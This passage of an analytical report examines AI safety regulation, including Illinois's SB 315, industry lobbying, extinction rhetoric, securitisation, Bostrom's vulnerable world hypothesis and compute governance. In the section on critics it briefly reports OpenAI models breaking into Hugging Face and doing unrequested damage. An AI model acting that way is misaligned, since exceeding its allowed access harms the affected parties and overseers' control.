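In 2011 Congress exempted manufacturers with revenue of $1 million or less from many of the outside tests for any product of which they made 7,500 units or fewer, but they still had to meet the lead limits. Two House members voted against the change. If the large toymakers wanted to keep the testing burden on small ones, they failed.

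### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) had a threshold from the start. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law, after California and New York, and the first to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state Senate passed it, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack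 without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

The heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From 2028 these companies must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an outside auditor to check that they did. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, with details such as its release date and intended uses, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a large company can't avoid the audit by moving its research into a small subsidiary.

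Both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). In a statement released by Illinois Senate Democrats, Anthropic said it was the first AI laboratory to support it. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes a "fierce tech lobby" that did not include OpenAI or Anthropic. The Trump administration opposed any state law regulating AI developers. The only votes against the bill came from five Republican senators.

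It is hard to call this law a moat, because a firm earning $10 million has none of the expensive duties, and a firm that can afford 10²⁶ operations can afford a short report. OpenAI more plausibly gains from uniform rules. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI favours what it calls "reverse federalism", in which matching state laws add up to a national standard. Legislators estimated that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market.

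A better reason for suspicion is that the law may require too little of the companies that support it. The auditor checks only whether a company followed its own framework. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, said a company could follow its framework fully and still release something risky. Penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), and $3 million is 0.015% of $20 billion. A large developer that already publishes a framework would pay little and gain a favourable audit to show its critics. This would be weak capture at most, since an audited promise is better for the public than an unaudited one, and there is no evidence that either company had a stronger clause removed.

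New York offers a clearer sign of a shift. Its legislature passed an audit requirement in the RAISE Act. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the requirement was removed during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, but WTTW News reports that New York kept a single audit, due when a company first becomes large enough to need one. Either way, the final law required less than the legislature had voted for. To show corrosive capture, someone would next have to find out which companies asked for the change.

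OpenAI had also backed a different Illinois bill that spring, SB 3444. Fortune (2026) reported that the bill would have shielded developers from liability for AI disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or did more than $1 billion in property damage. In the Illinois General Assembly's text, the shield applied only to developers that had published a safety protocol and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". SB 315 makes the largest developers publish their protocols without giving them a shield, which weakens the case for the shield as a reward for publishing. SB 3444 would also have removed much of a careless developer's reason to fear a lawsuit, so it looks more opportunistic than SB 315, even though both bills mention the same catastrophes.

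### What AI companies lobby for

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with experts about the industry influence they had seen. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. The researchers contacted nobody then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI. Interviewees saw a list of ways companies can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI.

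| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most of the interviewees feared that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using rules against competitors, and two of them doubted that this was happening. One said that developers had not yet made enough money from their products to try to keep competitors out, a reason that is no longer convincing. The other said that a regulatory barrier hardly matters when training a model costs a billion dollars, which is still true for the most capable models.

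Most interviewees also did not think American AI policy was already captured. Capture is hard to establish partly because Carpenter and Moss require a model of the public interest, and the interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation. Only preventing harm came up in most interviews. Seventeen interviews are too few to measure how common any tactic is, and people who work outside the companies have to infer what happens inside them. But the interviews can show what informed observers worried about in early 2024, which was mainly industry weakening the rules.

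Lobbying records support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence of purpose. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry employed 85% of them. According to federal disclosures, OpenAI spent $260,000 on lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024 across all the issues it lobbied on. The disclosure forms list topics and sums but seldom show whether a company wanted a clause tightened or removed. Wei and colleagues also found that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

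*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, identified 249 instances of what they classify as capture mechanisms. The most common were attempts to shape public debate and efforts to evade existing laws or interpret them contentiously. Companies and governments most often argued that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires restraint. Birhane and colleagues call the situation an emergency. Their count is good evidence of how much companies do, but showing that policy changed as a result would require a separate comparison for each law.

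*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, also holds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades. It puts more weight on the risk that professions threatened by AI, such as law, medicine and teaching, could press a regulator to protect their work in the name of safety. Carpenter and Moss's definition can cover any special interest, including these professions. A bar association that seeks to ban AI legal advice on safety grounds deserves the same scrutiny as OpenAI.

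### Extinction talk as a business strategy

Some critics argue that AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. They say that a product that might end the world sounds powerful, which attracts investors and customers, and that talk of a distant catastrophe draws attention away from harms the companies already cause, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. The Wire Science asked why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork" and argued that pointing to a hypothetical threat costs companies far less than dealing with present ones. In a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, *Nature* told its readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

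Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about distraction on the public. They ran three survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. They assigned participants to read nothing or to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later studies also how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

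Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not reliably lower their concern about immediate harms, which rose slightly in the first study. People in every group of the third and largest study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

One result went the other way. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result just missed the usual cutoff (p = 0.051, against 0.05). They asked more people the same question in the third study and found no drop.

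This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or jobs. But the participants read a handful of headlines once, and they could raise one rating without lowering another. A legislative committee has limited time, so it can't give more to one issue without giving less to others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

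Of the thousands of state AI bills that MultiState tracks, only a handful each session deal with catastrophic harm. This is a rough indication, because a count of bills doesn't measure the time or political effort behind each one, but it would be surprising to see so few if concern about catastrophe had crowded out other AI issues. Extinction may not even be an effective campaign subject. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about it have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

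OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, and Leading the Future spent millions to defeat Alex Bores. If the industry had a common plan to use warnings of extinction to get regulations that protect it from competitors, it would be unlikely to spend money to defeat legislators who took those warnings seriously.

The spending doesn't rule out a cheaper strategy, in which a company gets publicity from warning about a danger and then fights the law meant to address it. OpenAI's chief executive signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, and the company opposed SB 1047 a year later. That sequence is consistent with believing in the danger and thinking the bill badly written, or with only wanting to look responsible. Backing SB 3444 is harder to explain innocently. A company's public warnings can help a plaintiff argue that it foresaw a disaster, and the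 bill would have protected it from many such lawsuits.

The advertising claim is the hardest to test, because a true warning about a powerful product also advertises it. Anthropic said that its Mythos model was too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public. It gave up sales by holding the model back, but the announcement attracted a great deal of attention. A reader can learn more about whether the warning was true from outside testers than from the lost sales or the publicity.

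### The race with China

Companies also use fear to resist regulation. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that company representatives regularly tell policymakers that the United States must avoid regulating general-purpose AI to win an "arms race" with China. This argument relies on the danger of a hostile government having the best systems, and the companies save money if it succeeds.

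The strength of the China argument depends on the rule. A pause on frontier development might well let a rival catch up if the rival didn't pause too. But if a transparency law costs a developer 0.01% of its revenue, as in the invented example, it can't plausibly decide a race between superpowers. The same low cost also weakens the moat charge against the law. A company could reply that fifty different state laws would cost much more than one. That is a good argument for replacing them with a uniform rule, but a poor reason to have no rule.

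A reader can also check how a company acts when beating China would cost it money. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that China was going to win the AI race, and complained about the number of new rules that American states might pass. Nvidia had spent much of that year seeking permission to sell more of its chips in China. It argues that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That may be right, but on both state rules and chip exports, Nvidia's view of the national interest favours its own sales. Anthropic supports tight controls on chip exports, which hold back its Chinese competitors, so its position needs the same check.

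### DuPont and the ozone layer

A company's profit and the public's safety sometimes coincide. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the world's largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, but for the next decade it argued that the evidence fell short. In 1980 it helped found an industry alliance to oppose further limits. It also wound down its research on substitutes, which would cost more than CFCs and find few buyers while CFCs remained legal.

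In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. The next year DuPont and the alliance endorsed international limits. They had commercial reasons to do so. Without an international agreement, the United States might have acted alone and left foreign producers free to sell. A worldwide limit would also create a market for substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to supply. In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

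DuPont still resisted a complete phase-out. Three senators had reminded its chairman, Richard Heckert, of the old promise, and on 4 March 1988 he replied that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a NASA-organised panel reported that ozone was already declining over the populated northern latitudes as well as over Antarctica. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

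The dates help separate the motives. DuPont's prospects in substitutes were about the same on 24 March as on 4 March, so a plan to profit from them doesn't explain the reversal well. The new findings, and the embarrassment of defying them so soon after the letter, explain it better. Commercial advantage better explains DuPont's position in 1986, when it accepted limits while still disputing their urgency.

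The Montreal Protocol's limits moved policy towards the public interest, so under Carpenter and Moss's standard they were not capture, whatever DuPont intended. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040. A critic who looked only at DuPont's gain could have said the protocol protected the company with the best laboratories from competition. The years of lobbying before 1986 look more like an attempt at corrosive capture, and they delayed protection by an amount nobody can measure exactly.

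Many of the substitutes that DuPont and its competitors sold were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase down the main group of them. Finding this problem required studying what the new chemicals did in the atmosphere; examining DuPont's profits in 1987 would not have revealed it.

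## How a warning of catastrophe can serve authoritarian politics

Governments can also gain from a warning of catastrophe, usually more in power than in money. People who think their survival is at stake may let a ruler do things they would otherwise vote him out for. Political scientists call this process securitisation.

### From danger to emergency

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described this process, which they called securitisation, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker, usually a leader or an official, says that something people value, such as the nation, will not survive without action. An audience, such as voters or a legislature, accepts the claim. The government can then take measures that would normally break the rules, such as ruling by decree or jailing people without trial. If the audience rejects the claim, the speaker has only attempted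 securitisation.

Suppose a president announces that rogue AI is about to bring down the power grid. Without asking the legislature, he takes over the country's data centres and forbids newspapers to report what he does with them. If legislators and voters accept this, he has securitised AI. If the legislature instead debates the danger for a year and passes a licensing law that courts can review, normal politics has continued, even if the speeches were frightening.

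By that standard, most American AI proposals are still normal politics. Sanders compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons, but he is asking Congress to pass a statute. Bannon's call for the president to act alone comes closer to an exceptional measure, although presidents already have legal authority over some of what he wants, such as limits on chip exports. The SAFE AI Act mixes the two, because Congress would pass it in the ordinary way but it would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to use later.

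A real danger can also go through this process, as when a country suspends elections during an invasion. Wæver generally preferred to keep issues in normal politics, because an emergency cuts short debate over whether the response will work.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, point out a further problem with applying the process to existential risk. A threat is usually direct and close, like an army at the border, and people can tell when it has gone. A risk is a possible future harm, often uncertain and distant. Emergency measures against an army can end when the army leaves, but someone might always be about to train a dangerous AI model, so a government could claim indefinitely that the emergency continues.

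### What fear does to an audience

Securitisation depends on how people respond to fear. Stanley Feldman and Karen Stenner studied this in *Perceived Threat and Authoritarianism* (1997), using the 1992 American National Election Study, which interviewed about 2,500 adults. They measured authoritarian leanings by which qualities people said they valued in children, such as obedience or independence. People with authoritarian leanings were more intolerant and punitive than others, and this difference was larger among people who felt threatened, so threat did not simply make everyone more authoritarian.

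Marc Hetherington and Elizabeth Suhay (2011) found a different pattern in American opinion about terrorism. People with strong authoritarian leanings supported military force and limits on civil liberties no matter how threatened they felt. Those with weaker leanings held similar views if they felt threatened by terrorism, and were more liberal if they didn't.

The two findings may conflict because they concern different fears. Feldman and Stenner mostly looked at economic decline and hostility towards politicians and parties, while Hetherington and Suhay looked at physical danger. If people come to fear AI as they fear terrorism, support for emergency measures could spread well beyond those who usually like strong rulers. But both studies rely mainly on surveys, so it is hard to tell whether fear changed people's politics or the reverse.

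Later research has supported parts of each account without finding a general rule. Todd Hartman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,025 people in Britain and 1,041 in Ireland during the first COVID-19 lockdowns. Authoritarian leanings predicted nationalism and hostility to immigrants more strongly among people who were more anxious about the virus, as Feldman and Stenner would have expected. Mark Brandt and colleagues (2021) used answers from 60,378 people in 56 countries and territories, and found that the link between threat and political belief depended on the threat, the belief and the country. Fear of violence tended to go with right-wing cultural views, and economic fears with left-wing economic ones. In a 2023 meta-analysis of 325 studies of terrorism, Amélie Godefroidt found shifts towards conservatism and hostility to outsiders that were small on average.

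Experiments on fear of machines are fewer, and their results are mixed. Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray (2020) ran six studies with 3,312 participants and found that reminding people of robot workers reduced prejudice against other races and religions, apparently because differences between people seemed smaller next to a machine. Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz (2020), however, found that people who worried more about automation had more negative views of immigration. Both projects dealt with jobs, and neither measured support for emergency rule. Hoes and Gilardi showed people headlines about extinction from AI, but asked how dangerous they thought AI was, not how much power they would give a government to stop it. Someone could repeat their experiment with questions about surveillance, censorship and postponed elections. Until then, the claim that fear of AI makes people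 authoritarian is a reasonable guess from research on other fears.

### Warnings on behalf of humanity

Buzan and Wæver later used "macrosecuritisation" for attempts to securitise an issue on behalf of something larger than a nation, such as humanity. The political scientist Nathan Sears wanted such attempts to succeed, and in *Existential Security* (2020) he proposed a security policy that would put humanity's survival first. But his work on the great powers led him to a theory of why such attempts fail. He presented it at a conference in Montreal, according to Global Policy's *Two meetings*.

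Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but it and the Soviet Union could not agree on terms and went on to build tens of thousands of warheads. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) concludes that no attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far.

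The history of nuclear weapons is a good reason to doubt that warnings about AI will produce a world government. Scientists have warned about nuclear war for 80 years, with two destroyed cities as evidence, yet national governments have kept their independence and their weapons. Governments can also address a danger to everyone without emergency rule, as they did when they agreed to protect the ozone layer through ordinary treaty negotiations.

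The record is less reassuring about individual governments. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that the language of national security helped great powers justify nuclear deterrence and obscured the case for protecting humanity as a whole. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) uses the bomb as a warning of how states adopt a dangerous technology and then cannot give it up. Similarly, a government that hears that superintelligence could end humanity may conclude that it must build superintelligence first, and then use the race to justify secrecy and surveillance at home. Hobson and Corry have a similar worry about "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

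### The vulnerable world argument

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest argument that catastrophic risk justifies control. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and nobody could put one back.

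As an example, he imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government might ban nuclear physics, but students who wondered why would eventually work out the secret. It might confiscate glass and batteries, but could never find them all. In reality, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but nobody knew that until physicists investigated.

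Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He sets the bar for devastation lower than extinction, counting anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

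The default condition is roughly today's world. States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something almost everyone condemns. No international body can reliably make countries cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if it greatly harmed them.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this last group. That would be over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If 8,000 people could each destroy a city, police who stopped 99% of them would still fail to save 80 cities, and police who stopped 99.9% would fail to save eight. Punishment would not deter these people, and persuasion would have to work on nearly all of them. Bostrom considers several ways of changing people's motives or restricting technology and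 finds that each covers only some cases.

That leaves two general remedies. One is extremely effective preventive policing, which stops people before they act. The other is global governance strong enough to stop states from using a black ball against each other and to make every state police its own citizens. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones, around the neck. AI software flags suspicious behaviour to human officers, who can order an arrest. He estimates that, at about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output.

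Such a system would also accuse innocent people. If it wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, it would accuse about 8 million innocent people to find 8,000 plotters. Bostrom predicts that after several cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even to stay within that ratio, the system could wrongly flag no more than one person in 10,000.

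He does not recommend building the Panopticon. He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it's false. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages of surveillance and world government because, he explains, people already know them well. He adds that anyone making a decision would have to weigh them. He also suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and tighter control of the equipment used to make DNA.

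His discussion of timing would be the most useful part to a government that wants more power. A dangerous discovery might give only days of warning, and a surveillance system takes years to build, so waiting for proof could be fatal. He suggests that a state could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a future ruler could switch on, and proposes requiring several independent parties to give permission before it could operate. He also says that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, one superpower able to impose order on everyone else would be enough. A government seeking more power could quote that passage without the caveats.

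In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) replied to an early version of the argument. He doubted that technology was making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way, and warned of the downsides of relying too heavily on governance. If he is right about the trend, the case for surveillance is weaker, because it depends on how likely a black ball is.

### How large numbers outweigh everything else

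Bostrom's argument depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. Some writers on existential risk measure this by expected value, the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose a policy cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, it saves 8,000 lives on average. But extinction would also prevent future people from being born. The researcher Jason Matheney put their number at 10¹⁶, or ten thousand trillion. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) describes this as a low-range estimate for a humanity that never leaves Earth. With that figure, the same policy is worth 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today.

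Suppose that enforcing the policy would kill a million people. If only the living count, the policy is indefensible, because it would kill 125 times as many people as it saves. If 10¹⁶ future people count, it would save 10,000 times as many people as it kills. It would then break even if it reduced the risk of extinction by just one in ten billion, a change far too small for anyone to measure. The same calculation would also justify giving up free elections, fair trials and a free press. Bostrom, as quoted by Cremer and Kemp, once wrote that "even the tiniest reduction of existential risk" is worth more than saving a billion lives.

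The figure of 10¹⁶, however, depends on an unstated forecast about future risk. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, has estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. The philosopher David Thorstad points out that a high risk reduces the value of preventing any one catastrophe, because another is likely to follow. If the risk stayed at one in six every century, humanity could expect to survive only about five more centuries after this one. At today's rate of about 13 billion births a century, roughly 65 billion people would be born in that time.

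| People counted | Lives saved on average by a one-in-a-million cut in the risk |
|---|---|
| Everyone alive today (8 billion) | 8,000 |
| Future people if the risk stays at one in six per century (65 billion) | 65,000 |
| Future people on Matheney's estimate (10¹⁶) | 10 billion |

Reaching the last row requires keeping the risk close to zero for a very long time. Ord hopes that humanity will get through a dangerous period and become wiser. Someone who doubts that people will become wiser could decide that only permanent control can keep the risk that low, so the calculation tends to favour powers that never expire.

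Very large numbers also make the answer sensitive to small errors. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50.5% chance that an emergency law will cut the risk by one in a million and a 49.5% chance that it will raise it by the same amount. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the law saves 100 million lives on average. If he has the two probabilities reversed, it loses 100 million. Nobody can predict the effects of an AI law that precisely, so in practice the calculation will tend to confirm whatever the official already believed.

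People can use expected value without ignoring rights. Ord himself argues that high stakes do not justify acting without integrity. The case for preventing extinction also doesn't depend on counting future people. A policy that cut the risk by one percentage point would save, in expectation, 80 million people alive today, which is enough to justify expensive safety rules.

### The step to emergency rule

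The likelihood of an AI catastrophe is not enough to justify emergency rule, partly because emergency rule has uncertain effects. In 1939 Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a nuclear bomb might be possible. The government eventually responded with the Manhattan Project, which built one. Bostrom recounts that many of the project's scientists justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but carried on after Germany's defeat. After the war many of them wanted international control of nuclear weapons, but by then they had little influence over policy. The original warning was sincere and the danger was real, but officials still used the resulting power for their own purposes. A government that took over AI companies in an emergency might likewise speed up the most dangerous work.

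The power itself may also create an existential risk, because lasting totalitarian rule would permanently destroy most of humanity's prospects without killing everyone. The economist Bryan Caplan made this case in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He argued that past totalitarian governments weakened partly because new leaders changed course and citizens could see that life was better abroad. Better surveillance could help a regime control its leaders and its people, and a world government would leave citizens no foreign country to compare it with. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a worldwide totalitarian government emerging within a thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more, though his reasoning doesn't depend on the number. Ord also counts an inescapable dystopia as an existential catastrophe.

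Safety researchers have made the same point about AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), from the Center for AI Safety, warns that rulers could use AI for censorship and mass surveillance to make their power irreversible. It also warns that governments could overcorrect. Fearing misuse by the public, they might watch everyone and restrict AI to a trusted few, who could then entrench themselves. The centre also published the 2023 statement on extinction, so people who take the danger seriously also share this concern.

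Anyone who defends emergency powers by citing existential risk therefore has to count the risk of permanent tyranny as well as the risk of extinction. Suppose a law reduces the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points but raises the chance of permanent tyranny by 0.2 points. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, the law makes things worse by its supporters' own standard. Many people would say that extinction is worse, since people living under a tyranny may still have lives worth living and some hope of escape. They would then have to say how much worse, because this law reduces the expected harm only if extinction is more than twice as bad as permanent tyranny.

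Irreversibility is the hardest of these considerations to apply, because it supports both sides. People could undo neither a permanent dictatorship nor extinction, so a government that waits for certainty might wait too long. Bostrom adds that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times could pre-empt a worse one begun in a panic. That is possible, but it assumes that the people who inherit the system will be as careful as those who designed it. The same reasoning supports using calm times to write strict limits on emergency powers, which would be much less dangerous if the designers turned out to be wrong. A court can end an unnecessary pause in AI training, with some months of progress as the main loss, but a camera network is much harder to remove once the police, the tax office and the ruling party all use it.

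### Critics from different directions

Cremer and Kemp both worked at existential-risk research institutes when they criticised their field. They agree that studying catastrophes is vital, but object that the field's most influential approach combines this study with three uncommon beliefs: that technology should transform human beings into something better, that the goal of morality is to maximise total well-being, and that the far future matters overwhelmingly. Bostrom's early definition of existential catastrophe would include a future in which humanity lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology. Most people would not put that in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone.

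Whoever decides which futures count as catastrophes can also decide what governments may do to prevent them. Cremer and Kemp fear that governments could misuse the field's assumptions, and cite Bostrom's paper as an example of willingness to consider measures that people would normally find unconscionable. They want researchers to study extinction risk separately from the question of which future is best, and to leave more of the second question to democratic deliberation. Their criticism seriously weakens arguments that rely on 10¹⁶ future lives, but applies much less to a policy meant to prevent the deaths of people already alive.

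Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, denies that the danger is real. In *The Myth of AGI* (2024) he argues that artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do any intellectual task, is an incoherent idea. He says people who predict disaster wrongly attribute desires and a will to survive to machines, and wrongly assume that great intelligence would bring unlimited physical power. He would regulate particular uses of AI through existing institutions and worries that fear of AGI will lead to needless controls. His point about physical power is the strongest, because a machine needs electricity, chips and people who cooperate. His point about desires proves less, because a machine can do harm whether or not it has desires. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did damage that nobody had asked for.

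The investor Peter Thiel takes the political objection furthest. In four private lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025, he said that the Antichrist, the deceiver who rules the world in Christian prophecy, would win power by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising peace and safety. He said that such a figure today would want to stop science, and gave the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the AI-risk campaigner Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples of the type. Newspapers reported the lectures from recordings.

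Without the theology, Thiel's argument is close to Caplan's, and Bostrom did write that strong global governance would make the world safer. But many campaigners want something much narrower. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) says that people who warn of existential risk "push for centralised control". Its main evidence is one text by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which calls for an "off switch" and for international coordination to halt or strictly regulate advanced AI. Countries could allow inspections of data centres, as they do of nuclear plants, without giving up their armies or elections. Thiel's test also cannot distinguish a deceiver from someone whose warning is correct, because both would talk about the danger all the time.

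Thiel's motives deserve the same scrutiny as the campaigners'. He invests in technology companies that gain from light regulation, and he co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to police, intelligence agencies and armies. He worries about surveillance in the name of AI safety, but part of his fortune comes from government surveillance. His argument could still be right, but it would be more persuasive if he applied it to Palantir's customers.

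Some academic critics miss these divisions. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, and little attention to politics or the power of large technology companies. Their criticism of the literature is useful, but they put Thiel and Andreessen in the wrong coalition by listing them among the people promoting the idea of existential risk, although both men have attacked the campaigners.

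### Control without watching everyone

The case for the Panopticon assumes that anyone could cause a catastrophe with ordinary materials. But *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that, for now, building a frontier AI model takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity, and that only a few companies can carry out key steps in making the chips. A regulator can therefore find the developers without watching the public.

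The paper also lists concentration of power among the risks of controlling computing. Its authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, propose five limits. Governments should leave small-scale computing alone, use technology that protects privacy, and impose controls in advance only where the risk justifies it. They should also regularly review which technologies they control, and attach legal and procedural safeguards to every control. The paper explores a mechanism that would require several parties to consent before a risky training run could go ahead. If those parties were independent of each other, a ruler could not approve his own dangerous project alone.

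These limits would work best where courts and legislatures still function. A government that ignores judges will also ignore a promise to review its controls, although it might find it harder to bypass a technical lock whose other keys are held abroad. Exempting small computers is probably the most valuable protection for the public, because officials then have no safety reason to inspect what people do at home.

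That exemption may not stay safe. Sastry and colleagues note that better algorithms and chips could weaken the whole approach, and that some dangerous specialised models already need little computing. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today and the number halves every year. After ten years it would take about ten chips, and inspectors would have to look in offices and garages as well as data centres. The world would be much closer to the one Bostrom described, and a government that wanted to watch everyone would have a better argument for doing so.

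## Earlier dangers that expanded state power

Governments have claimed new powers in response to nuclear weapons, encryption, terrorism and a pandemic, and enough time has passed to see how they used those powers. For each case, we can ask whether the danger was real, who gained power, how the measure affected safety, and whether the government later gave the power back.

### Atomic secrets

Atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, so the danger was widely known when Congress responded with the Atomic Energy Act in 1946. The act transferred control of the technology from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the country's plutonium and enriched uranium and nearly all the plants that made them.

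The act also created a category of information called *restricted data*, and the worst offences involving it carried the death penalty. The category covered everything about making atomic weapons, producing their fuel or using that fuel for power, unless the commission decided that publication would do no harm. An official normally has to classify information to make it secret, but restricted data was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even if that person was a private citizen working from library books.

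Secrecy may have slowed some countries' nuclear programs, but nobody can say by how much. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies who had passed on the main secrets before Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946. The act also ended most cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs, and Britain tested its own in 1952. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, although its author had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar material.

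Officials also used secrecy to protect themselves. Between 1945 and 1947 doctors working for the bomb project and then for the commission injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. In April 1947 the commission told staff in a memo to keep documents about experiments on humans secret if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. This is good evidence that national security was a pretext, because neither reason has to do with keeping other countries from building a bomb.

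Congress later gave back some of the government's power over nuclear energy. In 1954 it let private companies own reactors under licence, and in 1974 it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which critics said could not both promote nuclear energy and regulate it. But restricted data, a legal category created in 1946, still exists 80 years later.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

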